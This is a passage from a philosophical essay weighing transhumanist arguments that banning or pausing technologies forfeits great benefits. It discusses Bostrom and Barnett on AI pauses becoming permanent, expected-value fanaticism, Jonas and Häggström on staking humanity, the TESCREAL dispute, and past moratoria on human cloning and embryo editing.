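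He also argued that a long pause would be extremely hard to enforce. Countries can't agree to abolish tax havens, and a country that broke a ban on AI would gain far more than a tax haven does. He estimated that the computation needed to train a system with human-level ability might eventually cost only about $1 million at 2023 prices. The price of computation had been halving every two or three years, so even if a ban on making hardware raised prices elevenfold, it would lose its effect within about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and governments could prevent their discovery only by policing research and publication. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, although he said he was uncertain.

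One reader replied that this was a reason not to worry. Countries would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted a world police state, the reader argued, so campaigning for a pause would make such a state only slightly more likely. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian governments were common in the twentieth century. This shows that such governments arise, but not that countries would create a global one to enforce a ban. Another reader thought that a pause of several decades would be well worth it if it gave even a 20 per cent chance of being fairly sure that AI was safe.

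### How a halt could become permanent

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom used "permaban" for a pause that starts as a short measure and is never lifted, and he suggested several ways this could happen. Governments might make the pause permanent by law or keep extending it.

Stigma is one reason a ban might never end. If officials introduce a moratorium for practical reasons, they can lift it when those reasons no longer apply. But if the moratorium comes from a mass movement against AI that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful, a politician who proposes to end it will suffer politically, however safe the technology has become.

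Procrastination could also keep a ban from ending. Bostrom compared it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still in the future, so people say "not today". This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. Suppose the decision always rests with people who are neither very old nor very ill. They can wait a few decades, and by then they have been replaced by a new group of healthy decision-makers who can also wait.

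Going by Bostrom's own timing model, this would usually cause a long delay, not an endless one. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value every year. A committee whose members are always forty, each with a 0.25 per cent chance of dying in the coming year, would launch after about 32 years, when the risk had dropped below 2 per cent. The model gives 9.4 years for the population as a whole. The committee would wait for ever only if something kept it from recognising that the risk had fallen, which would happen if, as Barnett worries, nobody can prove a system safe.

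Bostrom thought competition would probably prevent endless postponement, because a rival would launch first. The danger is greater if one actor is far ahead or if an international body has wide discretion over the date. An effectively enforced worldwide ban would remove those rivals, leaving no country where the work could continue.

He compared three kinds of pause with this in mind:

- **The leading developer stops for a while on its own.** Bostrom called this "relatively attractive". It requires no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can last no longer than the developer's lead, which he thought amounted to a few months at most.
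- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer, and is more likely to outlive its purpose. It may also exempt the military, which could concentrate the most powerful systems where the public has least control.
- **Countries agree on a worldwide prohibition.** If inspectors can check it, this may avoid the military loophole. It also carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, and the enforcement system could itself turn into a tyranny.

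He saw more promise in limited agreements. For example, the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest computing centres are idle.

Some of the dangers on Bostrom's longer list of possible failures arise when a pause doesn't hold, because work moves to less careful countries, signatories cheat, or campaigners lose credibility after warning of a catastrophe that never comes. Others arise when it holds too well, and a few, such as recession or political violence, could occur either way. The length of the list is a poor measure of how risky a pause would be, since many of the items exclude one another and he gave no probabilities. He also acknowledged that calls for a pause might do good even if they failed, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

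### Too weak to do harm, or strong enough to help

It seems difficult to argue both that a ban wouldn't work and that it would deprive humanity of a technology's benefits. A ban that can't stop the technology can't take away the benefits, and if people can keep a ban in force for as long as they choose, they can use the time to make the technology safer and then go ahead. In 2000, More made himself vulnerable to this objection by giving relinquishment no chance of working while also holding it responsible for billions of future deaths. Opponents of bans can avoid the objection only if they specify a particular kind of ban.

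The case closest to More's own argument is a ban that binds only careful people. Suppose a cautious developer could build a technology now with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A ban stops that developer, and a reckless one builds it five years later with a 30 per cent risk. The ban is clearly a bad policy, because it delays the technology by five years and adds 20 percentage points of risk. The technology still arrives, so the harm comes from the greater danger. Joy would therefore have the same reason as More to oppose this ban, and neither would need to believe that missing a utopia is a tragedy.

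A ban that holds only under a world regime is different, because it can buy safety and still forfeit everything. The regime would have the power to make people wait, and nobody outside it would have the power to make it stop. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how likely the halt is to become permanent. Let p be the chance of success without a halt, Δp the improvement that a halt would bring, and q the chance that it never ends. If permanent non-development is worth almost nothing compared with success, and the delay itself costs little, the halt is worthwhile when

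(1 − q) × (p + Δp) > p

which means that q must be below Δp ÷ (p + Δp). If a halt would raise the chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of permanence is below about 11 per cent. If it would raise it only from 80 to 81, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. Someone who thinks a permanently human future would be half as good as a successful posthuman one can accept more. For them, the limit in the first example is 25 per cent.

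Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will impose long restrictions with no set end. That range shouldn't be used for q, which is the chance that a halt, once in place, lasts for ever. Nobody has a good estimate of q, and it surely differs between a six-month agreement and a worldwide ban with its own police.

A ban could also hold for a time without making anything safer. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself, which would stop people from studying the dangers. When such a ban failed, the technology would be no safer than before, and more powerful computers might make its arrival more abrupt. A ban that forbids building a system but allows research on how to control it avoids this problem, but it is harder to enforce because that research overlaps with the research needed to build the system.

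The objection has less force on the person-affecting view. A fifty-year ban would be enough to deprive most people alive today of a much longer life, and Grace's examples suggest that people can sustain restraint for about that long without a world government. The loss to existing people from an ordinary ban is therefore much more plausible than the loss of humanity's whole future, which would require a permanent ban of a kind no one has yet managed to impose.

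## Whether a great loss creates a duty to take the risk

Premise 5 is that a loss of this size outweighs the risks of building the technology. It is the only premise about what people should do, and it doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a father could win ten million pounds for his family by betting their house. Missing out on that much money would be a great loss in the sense of premise 3. Whether he should bet still depends on the odds and on whether the house is his alone to risk.

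People who accept the premise may conclude that somebody has to build the technology, or only that nobody may forbid it. The second duty is less demanding because it leaves everyone free to work on something else. Either way, they need a rule for choosing when the results are uncertain.

### Expected value and fanaticism

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a lifeboat crew can either save 10 people from one ship for certain or go to another where they have a 20 per cent chance of saving 100. The expected numbers saved are 10 and 20, so under this rule they should go to the second ship. Over many such emergencies, this policy would save about twice as many people, which is much of the rule's appeal. But humanity can't rely on averaging over many attempts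 if a single failure means extinction.

Now let a permanently human future be worth 1, a posthuman future N, and extinction 0. If x is the risk of extinction, building is better than never building when

(1 − x) × N > 1

which means that x must be below 1 − 1/N. If N is 10, the limit is 90 per cent, and if N is 1,000, it is 99.9 per cent. Bostrom's more cautious estimate of future lives implies that N is about 10<sup>14</sup>. People should then build even if their chance of survival were only a little better than one in a hundred trillion. Thorstad's corrections for future risks would reduce the absolute numbers of lives, but not by nearly enough to avoid this result.

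Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it favours a tiny chance of an enormous good over the certainty of a modest one. Fanaticism is hard to avoid, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life and can exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does each later one, which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has about two chances in 10<sup>22</sup> of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a tenfold gain that carries a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit will eventually refuse, because later trades can add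 very little.

Opponents of haste can use the same arithmetic, since extinction also forfeits N. Suppose building now has an 80 per cent chance of success, and waiting would raise it to 80.001 per cent. If the delay itself loses almost no value, waiting gains 0.00001 × N, which is a billion times the value of a permanently human future when N is 10<sup>14</sup>. But if there is also a one in ten thousand chance that the wait never ends, that risk loses about 0.00008 × N, eight times as much as waiting gains. Both amounts are proportional to N, so its size does not affect which is larger. A larger N makes it more important to choose correctly, but the correct choice depends on small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

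### Jonas's rule against staking humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas rejected this kind of gamble altogether in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Almost everything people do affects others, so everyone gambles to some extent with what belongs to other people.
2. In an emergency, a leader may even stake a nation's whole existence, for instance by going to war to prevent its destruction or enslavement.
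3. Nobody may take such a gamble merely to improve things, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.
4. Nobody may therefore make the existence or the essence of humanity a stake in a wager.

Jonas added that when predictions about a technology disagree, people should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He thought humanity had a duty to continue existing, and that no generation could waive this duty on behalf of its successors.

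If Jonas was right, premise 5 fails whenever the technology carries a risk of extinction and its purpose is improvement, however large the improvement. He and Bostrom both put survival first, but Jonas could accept a future in which people remain human for ever, which Bostrom counted as a disaster.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost every act, since each has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. A workable version needs a threshold below which people may ignore the risk. Transhumanists can also appeal to Jonas's exception for emergencies, as Bostrom's claim that humanity has no chance without technology suggests. But Christiano put the combined risk from natural disasters and hostile aliens below 0.01 per cent a year, which is hardly an emergency. Ageing kills individuals, but humanity has survived it throughout its history, so it doesn't easily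 fit the exception either.

Jonas also wanted to protect humanity's essence, so he could have opposed becoming posthuman even if it were perfectly safe. That part of his rule depends on his view of what makes human life valuable. Someone who rejects that view could still agree that nobody should risk extinction for the sake of improvement.

### Who may expose everyone to a risk

Even a gamble with good odds may be wrong if the gambler is staking other people's lives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asked readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge starts to open and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

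Häggström, who later criticised Bostrom's timing paper, compared the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thought Altman had a stronger duty of restraint because nobody knows the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman, unlike the driver, does not ask for permission.

Häggström's most debatable assumption is that the harm from failure would be many orders of magnitude greater than the benefit from success. That is plausible for one commercial product, but transhumanists would deny it for superintelligence as a whole. In Bostrom's model, a person alive today stands to lose about forty years of life and might gain more than a thousand.

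Häggström agreed that some risks are too small to matter. He wouldn't object to a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of catastrophe, which he thought was smaller than the chance of setting off a global disaster by crossing the street. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people is harder to dismiss, because it means 8,000 expected deaths. Using Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future people instead of the present population raises the expected deaths to ten billion. Häggström took the 8,000 deaths seriously, but he didn't think they settled the matter, since multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms leads back to the problem of fanaticism. He had also come to think that this debate didn't need to bring in future generations, because he thought AI might kill people now alive.

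The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. That reason comes close to Jonas's exception, since it concerns survival and not just improvement. Häggström gave no figure of his own, but he judged the current risk to be well into double digits and far above his limit. He argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they deploy it.

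He also warned against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49 per cent. A Faust parameter therefore has to apply to the development of AI as a whole.

Doctors ask patients for informed consent, but this practice is hard to extend to technologies that affect everyone. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that if each person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. Without a veto, individuals can't opt out, and he thought it wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström accepted that the medical standard doesn't fit and proposed democratic consent instead. This would require elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw no sign of either.

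Elections would be better than letting a few companies decide, but they wouldn't obtain everyone's consent. American voters can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil, and children and future generations can't vote. Majorities impose risks on minorities when they approve roads and power stations, but those risks are small, and most people share in the benefits. Majority approval is a weaker justification when everyone faces a substantial chance of death.

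This objection applies mainly to technologies that endanger people who don't use them. Someone who takes an experimental anti-ageing drug mostly risks their own life and can decide for themselves, but nobody can launch superintelligence only for those who want to take the risk.

### Deaths under the status quo

Transhumanists can reply that nobody agreed to die of old age either, and that a ban would impose those deaths on people who never consented to the ban. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in 2023, calling preventable deaths that occur because someone stopped AI development "a form of murder". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes this passage and treats it as an appeal to the distant future, but Andreessen's examples were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people today.

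Whether he was right depends partly on whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference doesn't matter in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom intending to do the same, but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad as Smith.

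Philippa Foot gave examples that support the opposite view. A doctor with a limited supply of a drug may use it to save five patients instead of one who needs the whole amount, but may not kill one patient to save five with his organs. Rachels's example also differs from a moratorium because Jones wants the boy to die and could save him without endangering anybody.

However, people who ban a technology stop others from helping, which goes beyond failing to help. Someone who holds back a swimmer on her way to rescue a drowning child is more to blame than a bystander who stays on the beach. This makes Andreessen's comparison less absurd than it may sound. But Foot also described a driver who can reach five people in danger only by running over someone trapped on the road. He mustn't do it, and a passer-by would be right to stop him. People who want to block superintelligence believe they are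 in the passer-by's position.

The trapped person gains nothing from the rescue, whereas people exposed to the risks of superintelligence might also live much longer because of it. In that respect, launching it is more like operating on an unconscious patient, which surgeons may do when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. But launching superintelligence isn't equally in everyone's interest. In Bostrom's model, the old could reasonably accept a much higher risk than the young, and a developer who went ahead would expose both to the same launch.

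Even someone who thinks killing and letting die are equally bad has no reason to oppose every pause, because they would have to compare the deaths on each side. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point prevents about as many expected deaths as ordinarily occur in sixteen months. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die should accept a longer wait. Deaths from ageing count heavily against waiting on either view, but a moratorium amounts to mass murder only if the rescue it prevents was safe enough to permit.

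### Popper and Berlin on utopia

Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin had made a related complaint about politics, with twentieth-century totalitarian governments in mind. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted the piecemeal reformer, who tackles a definite evil such as disease or unemployment and corrects mistakes along the way, with the utopian planner, who tries to rebuild the whole of society according to an ideal. He argued that people agree much more easily on whether hunger is bad than on what a perfect society would be like, so the planner will have to suppress those who disagree. Because the ideal is so far off, the planner can also dismiss each generation's suffering as temporary.

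Berlin argued in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) that if people could achieve a perfect and permanent solution to human problems, no sacrifice would be too great. He denied that they could, because genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict, and no society can have all of them in full. Sacrifices made for such a society therefore cause certain loss and cannot achieve their aim.

Berlin's worry about what people might sacrifice for utopia is close to the problem of fanaticism. N cancels out when people compare two ways of reaching the same future, but not when they weigh that future against the lives of people today. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Someone who judged actions only by expected value might conclude that it was right to kill ten million people to achieve that reduction.

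Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, and people can avoid it by accepting limits on what they may do for the sake of a good outcome. Most people already believe that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, and they can still accept that five lives are worth more than one. But such limits also weaken premise 5. If people may not kill for an outcome, however good, perhaps they may not gamble with everyone's life for it either.

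Popper's distinction also doesn't count against all transhumanist projects. Ageing and dementia are definite evils, and medical researchers work on them by trial and error, much as he recommended. His warning applies better to a single irreversible launch, after which nobody may be able to correct a mistake. Berlin's point about conflicting values has less force against Bostrom, who imagined a vast range of possible lives rather than one ideal for everyone.

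### Gebru and Torres on the race to build AI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres revived the complaint against utopian thinking in a 2024 paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things a human mind can do. They used the acronym TESCREAL for what they considered a bundle of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves rapidly until they far surpass people, and modern cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

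*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, traces the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. In it, Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that this leads its members to build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those members evade accountability.

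Torres, who had belonged to the longtermist movement for years, explained the connection with utopia in a public conversation with Gebru, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Torres described two camps, accelerationists and "doomers", who both look forward to a future in which people become digital, live for ever and colonise space. They differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates the charge, arguing that the fear of apocalypse makes members of the group keener to build AGI first.

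Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics through Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. This is a good reason to ask whose idea of improvement transhumanists have adopted, but it doesn't show that any of the five premises is false. The claim about the race is more relevant to premise 5, because it concerns what people do once they believe a utopia is at stake.

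*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom made posthuman futures seem obligatory, not merely possible, by defining failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster. Some of his writing supports this charge. One phrase the chapter quotes, "extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable", does not, because it describes a bad posthuman world, not a refusal to build one. His category of "crunches" is better evidence. The definition alone creates no duty, but a duty follows if people also adopt maxipok, which Bostrom proposed only as a rule of thumb for maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome.

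*Endgame Philosophy* makes a stronger point about present suffering. Someone who followed Bostrom's simplified instruction to minimise existential risk would have little reason to prevent a genocide that left humanity's long-term prospects unchanged. Bostrom classed the genocide of a single people as a local disaster, and wrote in 2002 that the worst wars and epidemics, though tragic for those affected, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole.

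The same texts don't support a race, however. Bostrom thought a percentage point of safety was worth ten million years of delay, so anyone who accepted his figures and could choose the date would slow down. Gebru gave the example of someone who told her, more than ten years earlier, that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made preventing it the most important work in the world, because so many people might live in the future. That reasoning is fanatical, but it also favours fearing AGI over hurrying towards it.

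Bostrom's argument leads to a race only if people also believe that someone else will build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Häggström found this belief in the history of the leading companies. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Distrust of DeepMind contributed to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Häggström thought that commercial incentives and overconfidence about controlling AI also played a part. This history supports Gebru and Torres to the extent that hope for an enormous benefit helped persuade people to start building. But the hurry came from rivalry and money, which can drive people whether or not they hold a theory about future generations.

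### Replies to Gebru and Torres

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan agreed that the label identifies some real shared assumptions. Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to build AI, but both expect it to transform the future and think that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who argue constantly but both believe in elections. But Brennan thought it was a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but are not transhumanists.

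Brennan also denied that these groups act on fanatical arguments. Their philosophers usually treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and people who work on AI risk generally think that advanced AI is likely this century, not that it has a one in a billion chance of arriving. Many of them talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, though Brennan admitted that they find it hard to justify where they stop. This is a reasonable defence of how most of them behave, but a weaker defence of their principles, because someone with more confidence or power might follow an argument further than everyone else would like.

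Brennan then criticised Torres's own proposal to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Torres had argued that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. Brennan replied that for most of history only half of children lived to fifteen, compared with 96 per cent today, and that many disabled people depend on technology to survive. A halt would sacrifice the welfare of present people for an imagined better future, which is what Torres accused longtermists of doing. Brennan allowed that Torres might have overstated the position. If Torres is right about extinction, though, even someone who maximised expected value might support the halt.

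In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) conceded that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorse safety in public while racing ahead. He added that, until about 2022, people who worked on AI safety hardly dared to talk about slowing down, for fear of seeming like Luddites. But he rejected Torres's suggestion that no one with these intellectual roots can be trusted, even if they now call for a slowdown. He described much of Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper as "grievance archaeology", and accused them of misrepresenting the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They quoted Hinton's view that superintelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but left out the end of his sentence, where he said that bias and discrimination also need urgent attention.

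James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied from the political left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They shared some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites but argued that each TESCREAL philosophy also has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres had ignored. Hughes had been making this case for transhumanism long before the acronym existed. The article is linked from *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), a Bungacast podcast episode with Hughes and Sennesh.

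### Suffering in a large future

Another objection is that a very large future might contain so much suffering that forgoing it would be no loss. People who hold suffering-focused views think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Popper similarly wrote in 1945 that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical and that one person's pleasure can't outweigh another's pain.

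An advanced civilisation could cause suffering on a scale that is impossible today. A dictator could torture simulated minds, companies could create conscious programs and overwork them, and settlers could spread wild animals to other planets, where they would starve and eat one another as they do on Earth. Bostrom's more cautious estimate allows for 10<sup>30</sup> human lives in a billion years. Even if only one in a million were miserable, that would be 10<sup>24</sup> lives, about ten trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

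Whether a future that contains miserable lives is worth having depends partly on how much weight suffering is given. Suppose one miserable life cancels out w happy ones. The future is then worth having only if the share of miserable lives is below 1 ÷ (1 + w). That limit is one half when w is 1, 1 per cent when w is 99, and about one in a million when w is a million. If no amount of happiness can make up for a miserable life, even one such life makes the future worse than no future at all.

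In 1958, R. N. Smart published an influential reply to the most extreme suffering-focused view, which holds that the only aim should be to minimise suffering. He argued that on this view, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it. Most people find that conclusion unacceptable. Someone who accepts it would also have to deny that extinction or a missed utopia, the two tragedies in the Transhumanist Declaration, would be a loss. People with suffering-focused views can avoid Smart's conclusion by giving suffering extra but limited weight, or by holding that it is wrong to kill people even to prevent suffering.

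David Pearce also put suffering first, but he concluded that we should develop biotechnology, since forgoing it would preserve the pain that already exists. His argument is weaker if the technology also allows people to settle the stars. A future with 10<sup>14</sup> times as many people would contain less human suffering than a permanently human Earth only if the share of miserable lives were more than 10<sup>14</sup> times smaller. If animals counted too, the required reduction would be smaller, because wild animals vastly outnumber people. Even so, someone who cared only about the total amount of suffering would need to be extraordinarily confident that posthuman societies would abolish it everywhere. They might prefer to develop Pearce's biotechnology and remain on Earth.

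## How the argument met bans on biotechnology

Opponents of a ban on biotechnology can point to two different losses. The more familiar one is that patients will go untreated, and some will die before a delayed cure arrives. This objection doesn't depend on any view of posthuman life. Transhumanists added that a ban could also cost humanity the far longer and better lives of premise 1. People often combine the two objections, but they support different policies. A law that allowed all medicine but banned all enhancement would meet the first objection and still forfeit the posthuman future.

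### Dolly and the first bans on cloning people

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell taken from an adult ewe's udder. They had fused the cell with an egg whose nucleus they had removed, then implanted the resulting embryo in another ewe. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 such eggs. Within two weeks, President Bill Clinton had barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private researchers to hold off too. In June his bioethics commission advised Congress to ban attempts to create a child this way, with the ban to expire after three to five years unless renewed. Congress never passed such a law. In January 1998, nineteen European countries signed a protocol that bans the cloning of human beings and has no end date.

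The International Academy of Humanism objected in 1997 with a declaration in defence of cloning, whose signatories included Francis Crick, Richard Dawkins and Isaiah Berlin. They thought the benefits might be immense, and wrote that rejecting them because of old religious scruples would be a "tragedy". A year later, the Transhumanist Declaration described lost benefits in much the same way.

A ban on cloning children deprives people of no obvious large benefit. Some infertile couples might want a genetically related baby, but a clone lives no longer than anyone else and is no cleverer than the original. Opponents of the ban therefore had little basis for arguing that it harmed patients or forfeited a posthuman future. This helps explain why Barnett could count the moratorium on human cloning among those that became indefinite.

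### Kass and the four-year moratorium

The aim of cloning for research was to obtain stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. A scientist would clone a patient's cell, let the embryo grow for about five days and extract its stem cells. Researchers hoped that the patient's body would not reject tissue made from these cells. But extracting them destroys the embryo, and in 2001 the House of Representatives voted to ban cloning for both research and reproduction. President George W. Bush supported the ban.

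Bush also set up the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass. Kass had responded to Dolly with an essay arguing that people's revulsion at human cloning expressed a wisdom they couldn't fully put into words. In the council's *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), all eighteen members opposed cloning to produce children, but they disagreed about cloning for research. Ten recommended a four-year moratorium, seven would have let scientists proceed under strict regulation, and one took no position, according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002). Seven of the ten had wanted an outright ban, and joined the three who had favoured a moratorium from the start to make a majority.

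Anyone who feared that a temporary halt would become permanent had good reason to distrust that majority. Most critics talked about patients instead. Beliefnet's *Panel Calls for Temporary Ban on Cloning Research* (2002) summarised their view that saving existing lives matters more than protecting embryos. Christopher Reeve, an actor paralysed in a riding accident, urged senators to allow the research. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine objected to the recommendation in its bulletin *President's Council On Bioethics Issues An Unfortunate Recommendation* (2002).

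One dissenting member of the President's Council on Bioethics called the moratorium "logically flawed". Its supporters wanted to wait for better information, but a halt would have stopped the research that could supply it. The most promising work at the time involved growing tissue from people with known genetic mutations, in order to study their diseases and test drugs, and embryos left over from fertility treatment were no help with that.

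Hardly anyone who supported the research mentioned posthumans. Michael Sandel, one of the seven members of the President's Council on Bioethics who supported regulated research, opposed genetic enhancement. The people who thought furthest ahead wanted to stop the research. The Council's report treated the posthuman future as something to fear, describing cloning as "the first step toward genetic control over the next generation".

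The moratorium never became law. Progress Educational Trust's *US panel recommends therapeutic cloning moratorium* reported that two rival cloning bills had already stalled in the Senate. The House passed its ban again in 2003, but the Senate did not follow. Bush did limit federal funding to existing stem-cell lines in 2001, a restriction Barack Obama lifted in 2009. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. By then Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan had found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into very similar stem cells without using embryos, and much of the demand for cloning had gone.

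In hindsight, a halt from 2002 to 2006 would probably have done patients little harm. The critics assumed that cloning would lead to treatments soon, and it didn't. Their argument was still reasonable, since nobody could have known in 2002 which line of research would succeed, and Yamanaka relied on what others had learned from embryonic stem cells. But the number of people who have a disease is a poor guide to the harm a moratorium does, because the harm also depends on how likely the forbidden research is to produce a cure and whether another method will produce one anyway.

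### Fukuyama's most dangerous idea

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on Kass's Council and voted for the moratorium, attacked the posthuman future in *Transhumanism* (2004). *Foreign Policy* had asked eight writers to name the idea that most threatened humanity's welfare, and he chose transhumanism. He thought equality might be its first victim. In his view, people have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in beauty, intelligence or skin colour. He asked what rights people would claim if they turned themselves into something superior, and what rights would be left for everyone else.

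He also warned that human virtues and vices are linked. People who could never be violent couldn't defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy might never feel love. He suggested that even death may be useful because it lets the species adapt.

In his reply, *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) found three assumptions in the argument about equality: that there is a unique human essence, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. He rejected all three, arguing that people already differ enormously in ability yet remain equal before the law, and that societies have repeatedly extended rights to those who lacked them. In the journal abstract, he added that longer lives, better memories and more control over emotions would not deprive anyone of moral agency.

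Bostrom's reply is convincing about the basis of rights, since a very clever person has no greater claim to a fair trial than anyone else. It is less reassuring about power, because an enhanced minority might dominate other people whatever philosophers decide about rights. Answering that worry required wide access to enhancement, which Bostrom could recommend but not ensure. Fukuyama's point about virtues and vices is open to the Reversal Test, since he would have to explain why the present amount of jealousy is about right.

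This exchange is the clearest case of a dispute about the posthuman future itself. It took place in a magazine rather than a legislature, and patients and particular moratoriums hardly came up.

### Harris and Savulescu on a duty to enhance

Bostrom usually argued that enhancement would be good, but the philosophers Julian Savulescu and John Harris argued that people can have a duty to pursue it. In 2001 Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect, on the available information, to have the best life. The principle covers intelligence as well as disease.

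Savulescu later supported a wider duty with a story about two couples. One has a brilliant child who needs a cheap dietary supplement to stay brilliant. The parents neglect to provide it, and the child's intelligence falls to the ordinary level. The other couple has an ordinary child whom the same supplement would make brilliant, but they can't be bothered to buy it. Savulescu thought the two couples had behaved equally badly because their children end up the same.

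This adds a duty to premise 3. It has the same strengths and limits as the poisoned water example. Both children miss the same good, but someone might think parents have a stronger duty to preserve a talent than to create one. The supplement is safe and cheap, whereas genetic changes to embryos may be neither.

Harris reached a similar conclusion in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) by denying any important difference between treatment and enhancement. Vaccines already give people immunity they don't have by nature, and few people think we should do without it. Harris judged a change by how much good it does and how much harm it prevents. If he was right, a law can't sensibly permit all medicine and ban all enhancement, and the case for treating patients gradually becomes a case for posthuman life.

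The transition is gradual, but its two ends aren't equally urgent. A vaccine against smallpox prevents many painful deaths, whereas ten extra points of IQ might prevent none. And a duty to choose the best available option doesn't oblige anyone to allow research that would create new ones. Savulescu also thought haste was dangerous. In 2008, he and the philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that cleverer people would find it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, so humanity needed to improve its moral character as well.

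### Pinker and the cost of a year

In 2015 the argument again centred on patients. Scientists had begun to use CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and a Chinese team had tried it on human embryos that could not develop into babies. Several scientists called for a halt to attempts to start pregnancies with edited embryos. In *The moral imperative for bioethics*, a *Boston Globe* opinion piece, Pinker answered that the main moral goal for bioethics was to "get out of the way".

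Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, asked readers to think of friends and relatives who had died early or suffered for years from cancer, Alzheimer's or schizophrenia. Clinical Research News' *Steven Pinker and the Price of Bioethics* (2015) quotes his central claim, that "slowing down research has a massive human cost" even when the delay is only a year. He accepted that researchers must protect individuals from identifiable harm, but thought existing rules on safety and consent already ensured this. He objected to moratoriums based on vague principles such as dignity or social justice. He also argued that nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so policies based on fears about the distant future will probably do more harm than good.

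Pinker's argument was about delay and didn't depend on radical life extension or superhuman minds. His doubts about prediction count against confident promises of a posthuman future as much as against confident warnings.

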